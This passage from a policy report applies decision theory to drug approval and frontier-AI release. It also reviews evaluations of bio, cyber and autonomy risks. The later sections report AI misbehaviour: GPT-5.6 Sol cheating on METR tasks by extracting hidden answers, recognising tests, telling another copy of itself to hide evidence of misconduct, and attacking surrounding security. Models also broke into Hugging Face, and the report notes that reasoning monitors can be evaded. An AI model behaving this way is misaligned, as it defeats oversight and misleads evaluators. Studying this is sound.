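Most of the loss comes from false alarms. Harmful products are so uncommon that 89% of flagged products are safe. With these numbers, a product is worth deploying unless its chance of being harmful exceeds about 16%, and a flagged product has only an 11% chance. The test result therefore shouldn't change the decision to deploy, and a regulator who waits for this test gains nothing from the half-year delay. This conclusion depends heavily on treating a flag as final, as the last row shows. If a better test will follow, the weak one is useful for deciding which products should wait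 for it.

### Minimax regret and partial approval

All these comparisons need a value for *p*. Under ambiguity nobody has good grounds for choosing one, but a regulator may still know roughly how good or bad the outcome could be.

In decision theory, regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision the regulator could have made knowing the truth. Under the minimax-regret rule, the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2007) applied this rule to new medicines in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*.

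Suppose a new drug could turn out to be better than the existing treatment by 1 unit per patient, or worse by 4. If the regulator allows nobody to have it and it is good, the regret is 1. If everyone gets it and it is bad, the regret is 4. If a share *s* of patients get it, the regret is 1 − *s* if the drug is good and 4*s* if it is bad. These are equal when *s* is one fifth, and the worst regret is then 0.8, lower than for either extreme. In general, the best share is

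*s* = benefit ÷ (benefit + harm).

Twenty percent is also the break-even probability that the drug is bad. A regulator who could estimate this probability would treat everyone if it was below 20% and nobody if it was above. A regulator who cannot tell whether it is above or below 20% can limit the damage of being wrong by treating 20% of patients.

The share changes as evidence comes in. In one of Manski's hypothetical cases, patients on the existing treatment live an average of 3.5 of the next five years, while the average on the new drug could be anything from zero to five. Under the rule, 30% of patients get the new drug at first. After a year, 10% of them have died, compared with 20% on the old treatment. The share still falls to 28%, because the first-year results rule out the best possible outcome for the new drug as well as the worst. It then rises to 35%, 50% and 98%, and in the fifth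 year, when the new drug's average is known to be 4.3 years, everyone gets it.

Under Manski's proposal, companies would run longer final trials that measure the outcomes patients care about, and could sell a limited quantity of the drug in the meantime. The FDA would adjust the limit as results arrived, but it would not assign all patients at random. Manski also points out that wrongful refusals are often permanent, because once a regulator rejects a drug, people stop using it and no further evidence appears.

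The blog Healthcare Economist objects that it is hard to justify limiting a beneficial drug, or selling a harmful one at all. That objection would be decisive if the regulator knew which kind of drug it had, but it doesn't yet know. The blog's other objections, that insurers might not pay until full approval and that longer trials cost more, are harder to answer. Limited sales may also be unfair, because patients with the same illness would receive different treatments. Manski replies that patients would start with an equal chance of getting the drug, as in a clinical trial. But under his plan, who got the drug would depend partly on prices, insurers and doctors, so the chances would not be equal.

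The rule also depends heavily on the worst case. If the possible harm is 40 instead of 4, the share falls from 20% to about 2.4%, so someone still has to judge which outcomes are possible. The rule does not always select a single policy. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) shows that infinitely many policies can satisfy it when the data reveal too little about the outcome of interest.

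### Harm that does not shrink with the number of users

Partial approval suits a pill because giving it to a fifth of the patients limits the possible harm to a fifth. But with antibiotics in animal feed, resistant bacteria that emerge on a few farms can spread to all the others. If any use at all could bring the full harm of 4, allowing a one-fifth share has a worst regret of 4 instead of 0.8, compared with 1 for a complete ban.

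Many hazards fall between these cases. Suppose a harmful product does a fixed amount of damage *F* however few people use it, and the rest of the 4 units grows with the number of users. The worst regret is then the larger of *F* + (4 − *F*) × *s* and 1 − *s*. If *F* is 0.5, the best share is about 11%, with a worst regret of 0.89. If *F* is greater than 1, even the smallest release has a higher worst regret than a ban. Under this rule, a staged release therefore makes sense only if the damage the first few users could cause is smaller than the product's whole benefit.

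### The value of keeping options open

A regulator who forbids a product today can usually permit it later, but may be unable to take back permission once it is given. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of this difference in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) gives a simple version of the argument, using the example of a tract of land that a developer cannot restore after building on it.

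The same reasoning applies to a product that nobody can withdraw. Suppose its first year is worth 10 on average. Its later years are worth 90 if it is safe, which has an 80% chance, and −300 if it is harmful. The later years are then worth an average of 72 − 60 = 12, so deploying now is worth 22 and passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator waits a year and learns whether the product is safe, it can permit the product only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, compared with 22 for deploying now.

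The option value is the part of this that comes from learning before choosing:

option value = average result of choosing after learning − result of the best choice without learning.

Here the option value is 72 − 12 = 60. Fisher shows that option value is never negative and does not depend on the regulator disliking risk. It comes from the information gained by waiting, so a pause in which nobody learns anything about the hazard has no option value.

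The case for waiting also depends on the decision being hard to reverse. If the regulator could deploy the product, learn the truth during the first year and then withdraw it if necessary, deploying now would be worth 10 + 72 = 82, more than waiting. But delay can also cause irreversible losses, since a patient who dies during the wait gets nothing from a later approval. The OECD notes in its explanation of option value that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

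In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied whether the prospect of better science justifies more caution now. They considered harms that build up with exposure, such as those from asbestos and greenhouse gases, and also mention the doubts in the 1980s about AIDS in blood products. In their model, the prospect of learning more favours delay because society may avoid sacrifices that prove unnecessary, but it also favours acting now because exposure accumulates until the answer arrives.

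The case for acting first wins only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their "risk aversion". Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they save more when their future becomes riskier. If *v* is the satisfaction people get from what they consume, and each prime mark stands for one more derivative, the condition is

−*v*‴ ÷ *v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″ ÷ *v*′).

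The formula for *v* that economists use most often includes a number for how much people dislike risk in proportion to their wealth. The condition holds only if that number is below 1, and economists often assume it is higher. When it is higher, expecting more research is a reason to take fewer precautions today than if no research were coming, though some may still be worthwhile. Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to preserve flexibility when uncertainty increases has "a weak economic basis".

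### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to technologies that could spread through the whole economy, with generative AI as their main example. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to go back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become.

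In the main version of the model, a sector should switch when

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × lasting loss if it cannot switch back.

Here *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would occur if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector is stuck with the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors can switch.

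In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average of 20 years before the disaster appears, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. The disaster would cause yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

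In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its damage would also grow faster. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so a loss that grows by 3.8% a year barely shrinks in present value. If that loss is permanent, it counts about seven times as heavily as a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year. A small change in the assumed growth rate can therefore greatly change the recommended pace of deployment.

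Adoption also starts slowly because the new technology begins no better than the old one. With these numbers, fewer than 6% of sectors should have switched by year 20 at either growth rate. If the technology started 50% better and then improved by 2.6% a year, about 12% of sectors should switch immediately.

The case for slow adoption is strongest under these conditions:

- The damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.
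- Some users would be unable to give the technology up.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, even if hardly anyone is using the technology.
- The technology does not yet have a large advantage over what it would replace.

Gans (2024) disputes the third condition in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harm only by using a technology, slow adoption also slows learning. Suppose a technology can be used for two periods, and each period of use brings a benefit of 1 but also damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. Without learning, the regulator should allow it only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If full use in the first period would reveal the harm, and the regulator could then stop it, allowing the technology is worthwhile up to a 40% chance. Gans finds that when users cannot go back, caution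 regains some value, and a partial release may be best.

Evidence from drugs falls between these two models. Trials of a few thousand people find common harms, as the rule of three implies, but rare ones may appear only after approval. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in direct proportion to use. If instead the first few thousand users reveal most of what regulators need to know, a small release can provide much of that information with far less risk.

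In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies generally adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax on the technology would slow adoption but would not change which sectors adopt first, and those might be the most dangerous ones. A government could instead bar the technology from high-risk sectors until a fixed date and let the others choose when to adopt. To do this, the regulator needs some knowledge of which sectors are high-risk, which it may not have.

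### What delay has cost in medicine

Each of these methods requires an estimate of what people lose while a regulator waits. The economist Sam Peltzman made an influential early estimate in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of the 1962 drug law. The number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half after the law took effect. Peltzman used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and attributed most of the fall to it. He concluded that patients had lost more from going without new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

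The prediction is open to doubt because the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, where the rules were looser. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough.

Critics of the FDA often cite beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing the licensing of AI models, the agency first approved the beta-blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay claims that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, but does not give a source or explain the calculation.

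Such estimates usually multiply the lives a drug could save each year by the years of delay. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 people a year if every suitable patient took it, and approval came eight years late. Multiplying gives 80,000 deaths. But if only a third of those patients would have received the drug, and the trial showing that it saved lives appeared two years before approval, the delay caused about 6,700 deaths. The timing of the evidence matters a great deal for beta-blockers, because results from the main trials showing that they prevent deaths after a heart attack appeared only in the early 1980s. Practolol, one of the first beta-blockers to look promising for heart attack patients, damaged some patients' eyes and bowels, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the 1970s.

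A fair estimate would also subtract the harm that delay prevents. A faster FDA might have approved propranolol sooner, but it might also have approved thalidomide. The essay argues more convincingly that officials get blamed for dangerous drugs but seldom for slow approvals, which gives them a reason to be too cautious. Siegel and Roberts, two health-policy researchers, drew a similar lesson from the AIDS protests and wanted the FDA to weigh the consequences of delay alongside the risks of early access, and to adapt its approach to each case.

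In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat looked for the standard of proof for each disease that would minimise the expected harm from approving bad drugs and refusing good ones. They found that the FDA's usual standard was much too strict for deadly diseases with few treatments, such as pancreatic cancer, and somewhat too lenient for some less deadly conditions.

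The reasoning is easiest to see if the regulator can estimate the chance that a drug works. It should approve the drug when

chance that it works > cost of a wrong approval ÷ (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal).

If wrongly refusing a drug would do four times as much harm as wrongly approving it, a 20% chance that the drug works is enough to justify approval. If wrongly approving it would do four times as much harm, the drug needs an 80% chance. As Manski points out, the FDA's usual statistical tests limit the chance of approving a useless drug but do not measure how much harm either mistake would do. However, if a regulator lowers its standard, companies may respond by submitting weaker drugs, which would reduce the share that work.

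### The objection to invented probabilities

The usual objection to these calculations is that regulators have to make up the numbers. Someone who wants to permit a product can choose a low *p*, and the result will look scientific, as the blood banks' estimate of one AIDS case per million patients did in 1983. Choosing *h* is just as contentious, since it means deciding how many people's small benefits outweigh one person's death.

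Manski accepts part of this objection. He argues that a regulator may have no good basis for asserting a probability, and his rule, minimax regret, does not require one. It is still the focus of his approach to public policy in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025). But the rule requires a worst case, which is also hard to identify when analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong.

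However, a regulator who refuses to state numbers still has to make the judgement. In the first example above, a regulator who holds the product back is acting as if *p* were more than 1%, or as if the harm were greater than 500, and one who permits it is acting as if the opposite were true. If neither publishes the figures, nobody else can tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much harm is acceptable.

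A regulator can also decide how much risk is acceptable separately from testing whether a system meets that limit. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure for an AI system, as an openly political decision, and that engineers then test the system against it. Aviation already does this by requiring that a safety-critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion hours. The testing method they recommend covers random failures and not deliberate attacks, but a regulator could separate the two decisions with any test.

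Estimates are also more credible when they come from people with no stake in the product. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Nobody can check whether the underwriters' probabilities for AI catastrophes are right, because there is no record of such events, but the estimates would be independent of the company that wants to sell the product.

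The arithmetic is most useful for finding the break-even point, because a regulator may be able to tell which side of it *p* is on without estimating *p* exactly. If the break-even point is 1% and informed estimates run from 5% to 20%, the regulator should wait, because every estimate is above it. If they run from 0.2% to 5%, the calculation cannot settle the question. A small release is then reasonable if the first users could do only limited damage and the regulator could withdraw the product. Otherwise, holding the product back is easier to defend, provided someone is using the time to narrow the range of estimates.

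## Which risks of frontier AI still lack a validated test?

To estimate the probabilities in such a calculation for frontier AI, a regulator has to start from tests of the models, usually called evaluations. Developers and outside groups run many of these, but a score helps estimate the probabilities only if someone has shown that it predicts harm outside the test. Nobody has shown this convincingly for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, long autonomous work or behaviour outside instructions.

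It is also hard to say what a test of a general-purpose model is valid for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A low score may therefore no longer hold once someone gives the same model better tools. The paper adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

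### Help with biological weapons

People fear that a model could help someone with no scientific training make a dangerous virus. Most tests for this risk question the model directly. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Novices who could consult a model scored only 28%, far below the models alone.

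Other tests set practical tasks on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed experts at tasks combining biology and software. It also checked one result in a real laboratory, where a model wrote and ran a procedure for a robot to assemble DNA. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

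All of these are substitute tests, because making a virus also takes hands-on laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with that work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them techniques or told them which materials to use. The tasks together resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of the time, without safety filters.

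Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

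Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% kept human cells growing, compared with 55% in the other group, a gap that chance would produce about 6% of the time. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the team devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

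One explanation for the weak result is that written advice cannot replace practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models for a task that involved choosing and joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, of whom only 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29).

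Those 29 participants may have been more able than the others, who would then have done worse than 41% even with good advice. Still, the models' errors clearly held many people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of them. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience was never much of a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about current models.

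Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The AI company Reflection describes a smaller exercise in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which novices had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus using either Reflection's Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. This design measures how much danger Beam adds to what is already available, not whether AI helps at all. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

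Even a large trial with current models could show only whether test scores predict success in a laboratory, and experts would still have to judge what that success implies about the risk of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not require participants to carry out the whole process. No one has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes, so researchers have no real cases against which to check their measures.

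### Cyberattacks

Evaluators measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a simulated computer network and counting how many steps of an attack it completes. Leading models can now complete every step on some of these networks. Once several models do so on the same network, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous, or by how much.

A simulated network may also lack the alarms and human defenders that would stop an attack on a real company, so success there could overstate the danger. But in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, so the skill carries over at least sometimes. These break-ins cannot be used to calculate the test's sensitivity or specificity, because investigators know about the attacks that worked but much less about how many failed or how lower-scoring models would have done against the same targets. The CDC's evidence for the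 hepatitis B antibody in 1983 had a similar weakness, because it came from people who were already ill.

For cyberattacks, a measure exists, but its predictive value is unproven. This gap should be easier to close than the one for biological weapons, because companies already pay people to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. With the owners' consent, researchers could run models of different ability against the same defended networks and compare the results with the models' scores in simulation. They would need reliable ways to keep the models from reaching other systems.

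### Long autonomous work

A model that can work alone for days could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed, and could speed up the development of more capable models. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures this ability by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. People with the relevant skills first do each task, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

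chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ],

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* is 1, the model reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR considered estimates above about 16 hours unreliable because it had few tasks longer than that.

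Cheating added a larger problem, because METR's (2026) estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how METR treats cheating attempts. In its June evaluation, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
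|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research. The inference is reasonable, but it would fail for a model that departed from the trend, and a large part of a safety test's purpose is to detect such models.

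METR updated its method in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

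It is less clear what a longer horizon predicts. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer could score every task, no task involved other AI agents, and few penalised a mistake. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the METR trend with OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, and finds that the length of real research task completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. Part of that gap could arise because staff give better models harder work, which would hold down success rates.

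Researchers can also directly measure how models affect people's work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot covered only one task, but with enough tasks the same design could show whether models with longer horizons speed up research.

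METR has also tried to measure how much faster AI development is getting inside a company, work that Luisa Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast about AI systems that improve their successors. After 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own danger threshold is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's best estimate is close to that threshold, and its range extends well below and above it. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders cannot check it.

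### Acting outside instructions

A model may also do something its user or developer has forbidden, such as hiding a mistake or bypassing a restriction. Evaluators look for this by putting models in situations that encourage misbehaviour. The results hold outside the test only if the model behaves the same way there. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

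Running more tests does not fix this. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without any misconduct would normally exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 30 of the 3,000 show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. Its misconduct rate in such situations could then be as high as 1 in 10. Evaluators do not know what share of tests a model recognises, so they cannot correct for it.

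Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. But if a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out its intentions and still misbehave. METR credits OpenAI with not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, and with monitoring the model's use inside the company. OpenAI told METR of incidents that included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Written reasoning can therefore help expose misconduct, but a model may have misbehaved even if its reasoning shows no sign of it.

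METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misconduct was open, because a company that notices small deceptions would probably notice larger ones. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection rather than improved. It considers it impossible to distinguish the two in a traditional evaluation before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

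Outside evaluators usually have far less access than that. METR (2026) had ten working days and used five tasks for its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its published summary includes no assessment of whether the model would follow instructions or pursue its own aims.

This gap most resembles the one blood banks faced in 1983, because no test can detect the hazard in a particular model. Researchers can train a model to have a secret flaw and check whether evaluators find it, much as toxicologists check their tests with chemicals whose effects they already know. This shows how well the tests detect planted flaws, but a flaw that developed during ordinary training might be harder to find.

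### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the science for governments, describes the choice they face as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but by the time they have strong evidence, people may already have been harmed.

Drug regulators face the same choice, but a drug stays the same while they study it, whereas AI models change faster than the studies. The trial with novices ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete, known as the time horizon, doubled about every four months. At that pace, it would have nearly tripled between August and February. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl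 wrote that the first edition of the safety report had needed an update within nine months partly because the time horizon had risen from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August.

One response is to validate a test across several generations of models, so that evaluators can use it on a new model before anyone repeats the slow study. For biology, researchers would give several models the same written test, then run a laboratory trial with each to see whether novices do better with the higher-scoring models. Drug researchers can validate a surrogate endpoint in a similar way, by comparing many trials.

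If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need many more people, about 250 in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Recording each step that participants complete would reduce the number needed, because more of them make partial progress than finish, but the trial would then be using partial progress as a substitute for success.

### Statistical limits on failure

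Some proposals try to establish an upper bound on a system's failure rate. Counting failures is impractical when they are very rare, since showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million uses without a failure. Levy and Perl recommend a method that needs fewer trials. To test an image classifier, it makes many small random changes to an image and records the classifier's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If those confidence scores follow a bell curve, the curve gives the chance of a failure too rare to appear in the sample. The method's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate that answer.

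The method depends on several conditions that frontier AI may not meet:

- A public authority has to set an acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl find that no major framework for regulating AI has done so.
- Someone has to define the range of inputs that the certificate covers. That is possible for a car's automatic brakes, but people can type anything into a general-purpose model.
- The scores have to follow a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment. Levy and Perl acknowledge that they do not always, and discuss language models given text with random typing errors as an example. Errors in the assumed curve matter most for the rarest failures, where there are no observations to correct them.
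- Failures have to be accidental, not the result of an attack.

Language models are sensitive to wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which slightly rewording harmful requests, without changing their meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. A certificate based on one set of phrasings would not cover the others.

Carpenter and colleagues start from possible catastrophes rather than from a model's failures. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past events omits the last two groups. They want scenarios written for insurance underwriters, which would move events out of the unimagined group, but permanent teams would have to keep writing them. Underwriters could give a government a rough estimate of expected losses, but that estimate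 would not show whether a particular model has a dangerous ability.

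## How have AI releases been decided without such tests?

Developers have released many frontier models without a validated test for any of these dangers. Each developer usually decides whether to release a model by using its own safety framework, a published set of rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. In June 2026 the US government also began to intervene, and within a month of its first order on the subject it had limited who could use two new models.

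### Three rules for an unclear result

A test can give good grounds for thinking that a model lacks a dangerous ability, good grounds for thinking that it has one, or neither. With unvalidated tests, unclear results are common. Companies and officials have used three rules for deciding what to do:

- The precautionary rule: treat the model as dangerous unless tests rule the danger out.
- The permissive rule: go ahead unless tests show danger.
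- The comparative rule: go ahead if the model adds little to the risk from models people can already use.

| Test result | Precautionary rule | Permissive rule | Comparative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ruled out | Normal release | Normal release | Normal release |
| Unclear | Treat as dangerous | Normal release | Depends on what other models can do |
| Danger shown | Treat as dangerous | Treat as dangerous | Depends on what other models can do |

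Developers who treat a model as dangerous usually still release it, but to fewer people or with stronger safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests.

The precautionary and permissive rules lead to different decisions only when the test result is unclear. Suppose 100 models get unclear results and 10 of them are dangerous. The precautionary rule puts safeguards on 90 harmless models, and the permissive rule releases 10 dangerous ones without safeguards. If the safeguards work, the precautionary rule is better when an unprotected dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as putting safeguards on a harmless one.

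The comparative rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the total danger. Comparisons such as Reflection's trial of its Beam model against Kimi K3 are easier to run than tests of absolute risk. But if each new model adds 10% to the risk from those before it, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), even though every model passes the comparison.

### Precautionary classification, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

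Developers write the precautionary rule into their frameworks. If tests cannot rule out that a model has reached a danger level, they treat it as if it has, which is called precautionary classification. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model would help someone with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It released Opus 4 with filters against such requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

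In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as "High" in biology, a level at which its framework requires extra safeguards.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices, which used the leading models of that summer, is the closest thing to a check on these two decisions. Its results were too imprecise to show whether either classification was a false alarm.

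On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level of its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

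OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of evaluations. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning during training and evaluation.

Firmer evidence arrived within 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it assembled a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

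These results are better evidence than a test of hacking knowledge, because Astra carried out the dangerous task itself. They don't show how much damage attackers would do with it. Still, OpenAI says the 7 August alarm was correct, and a developer that had waited for proof would have spent most of August working on the model under weaker controls. Confirming a biological risk would be slower, because a laboratory trial takes months.

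The timing mattered because a model can cause harm before its release. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early results on Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the break-in or these precautions.

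### What Astra's safeguards had to show

After OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it had to decide whether the safeguards would hold. That decision also requires tests that nobody has validated.

When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. But if each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers, automated systems that screen requests and answers, and looks for patterns of misuse across conversations. The refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how often an attacker would get past all these protections.

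OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access later to people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's reasoning about the danger that Astra might act outside its instructions was closer to the permissive rule. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard hacking tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

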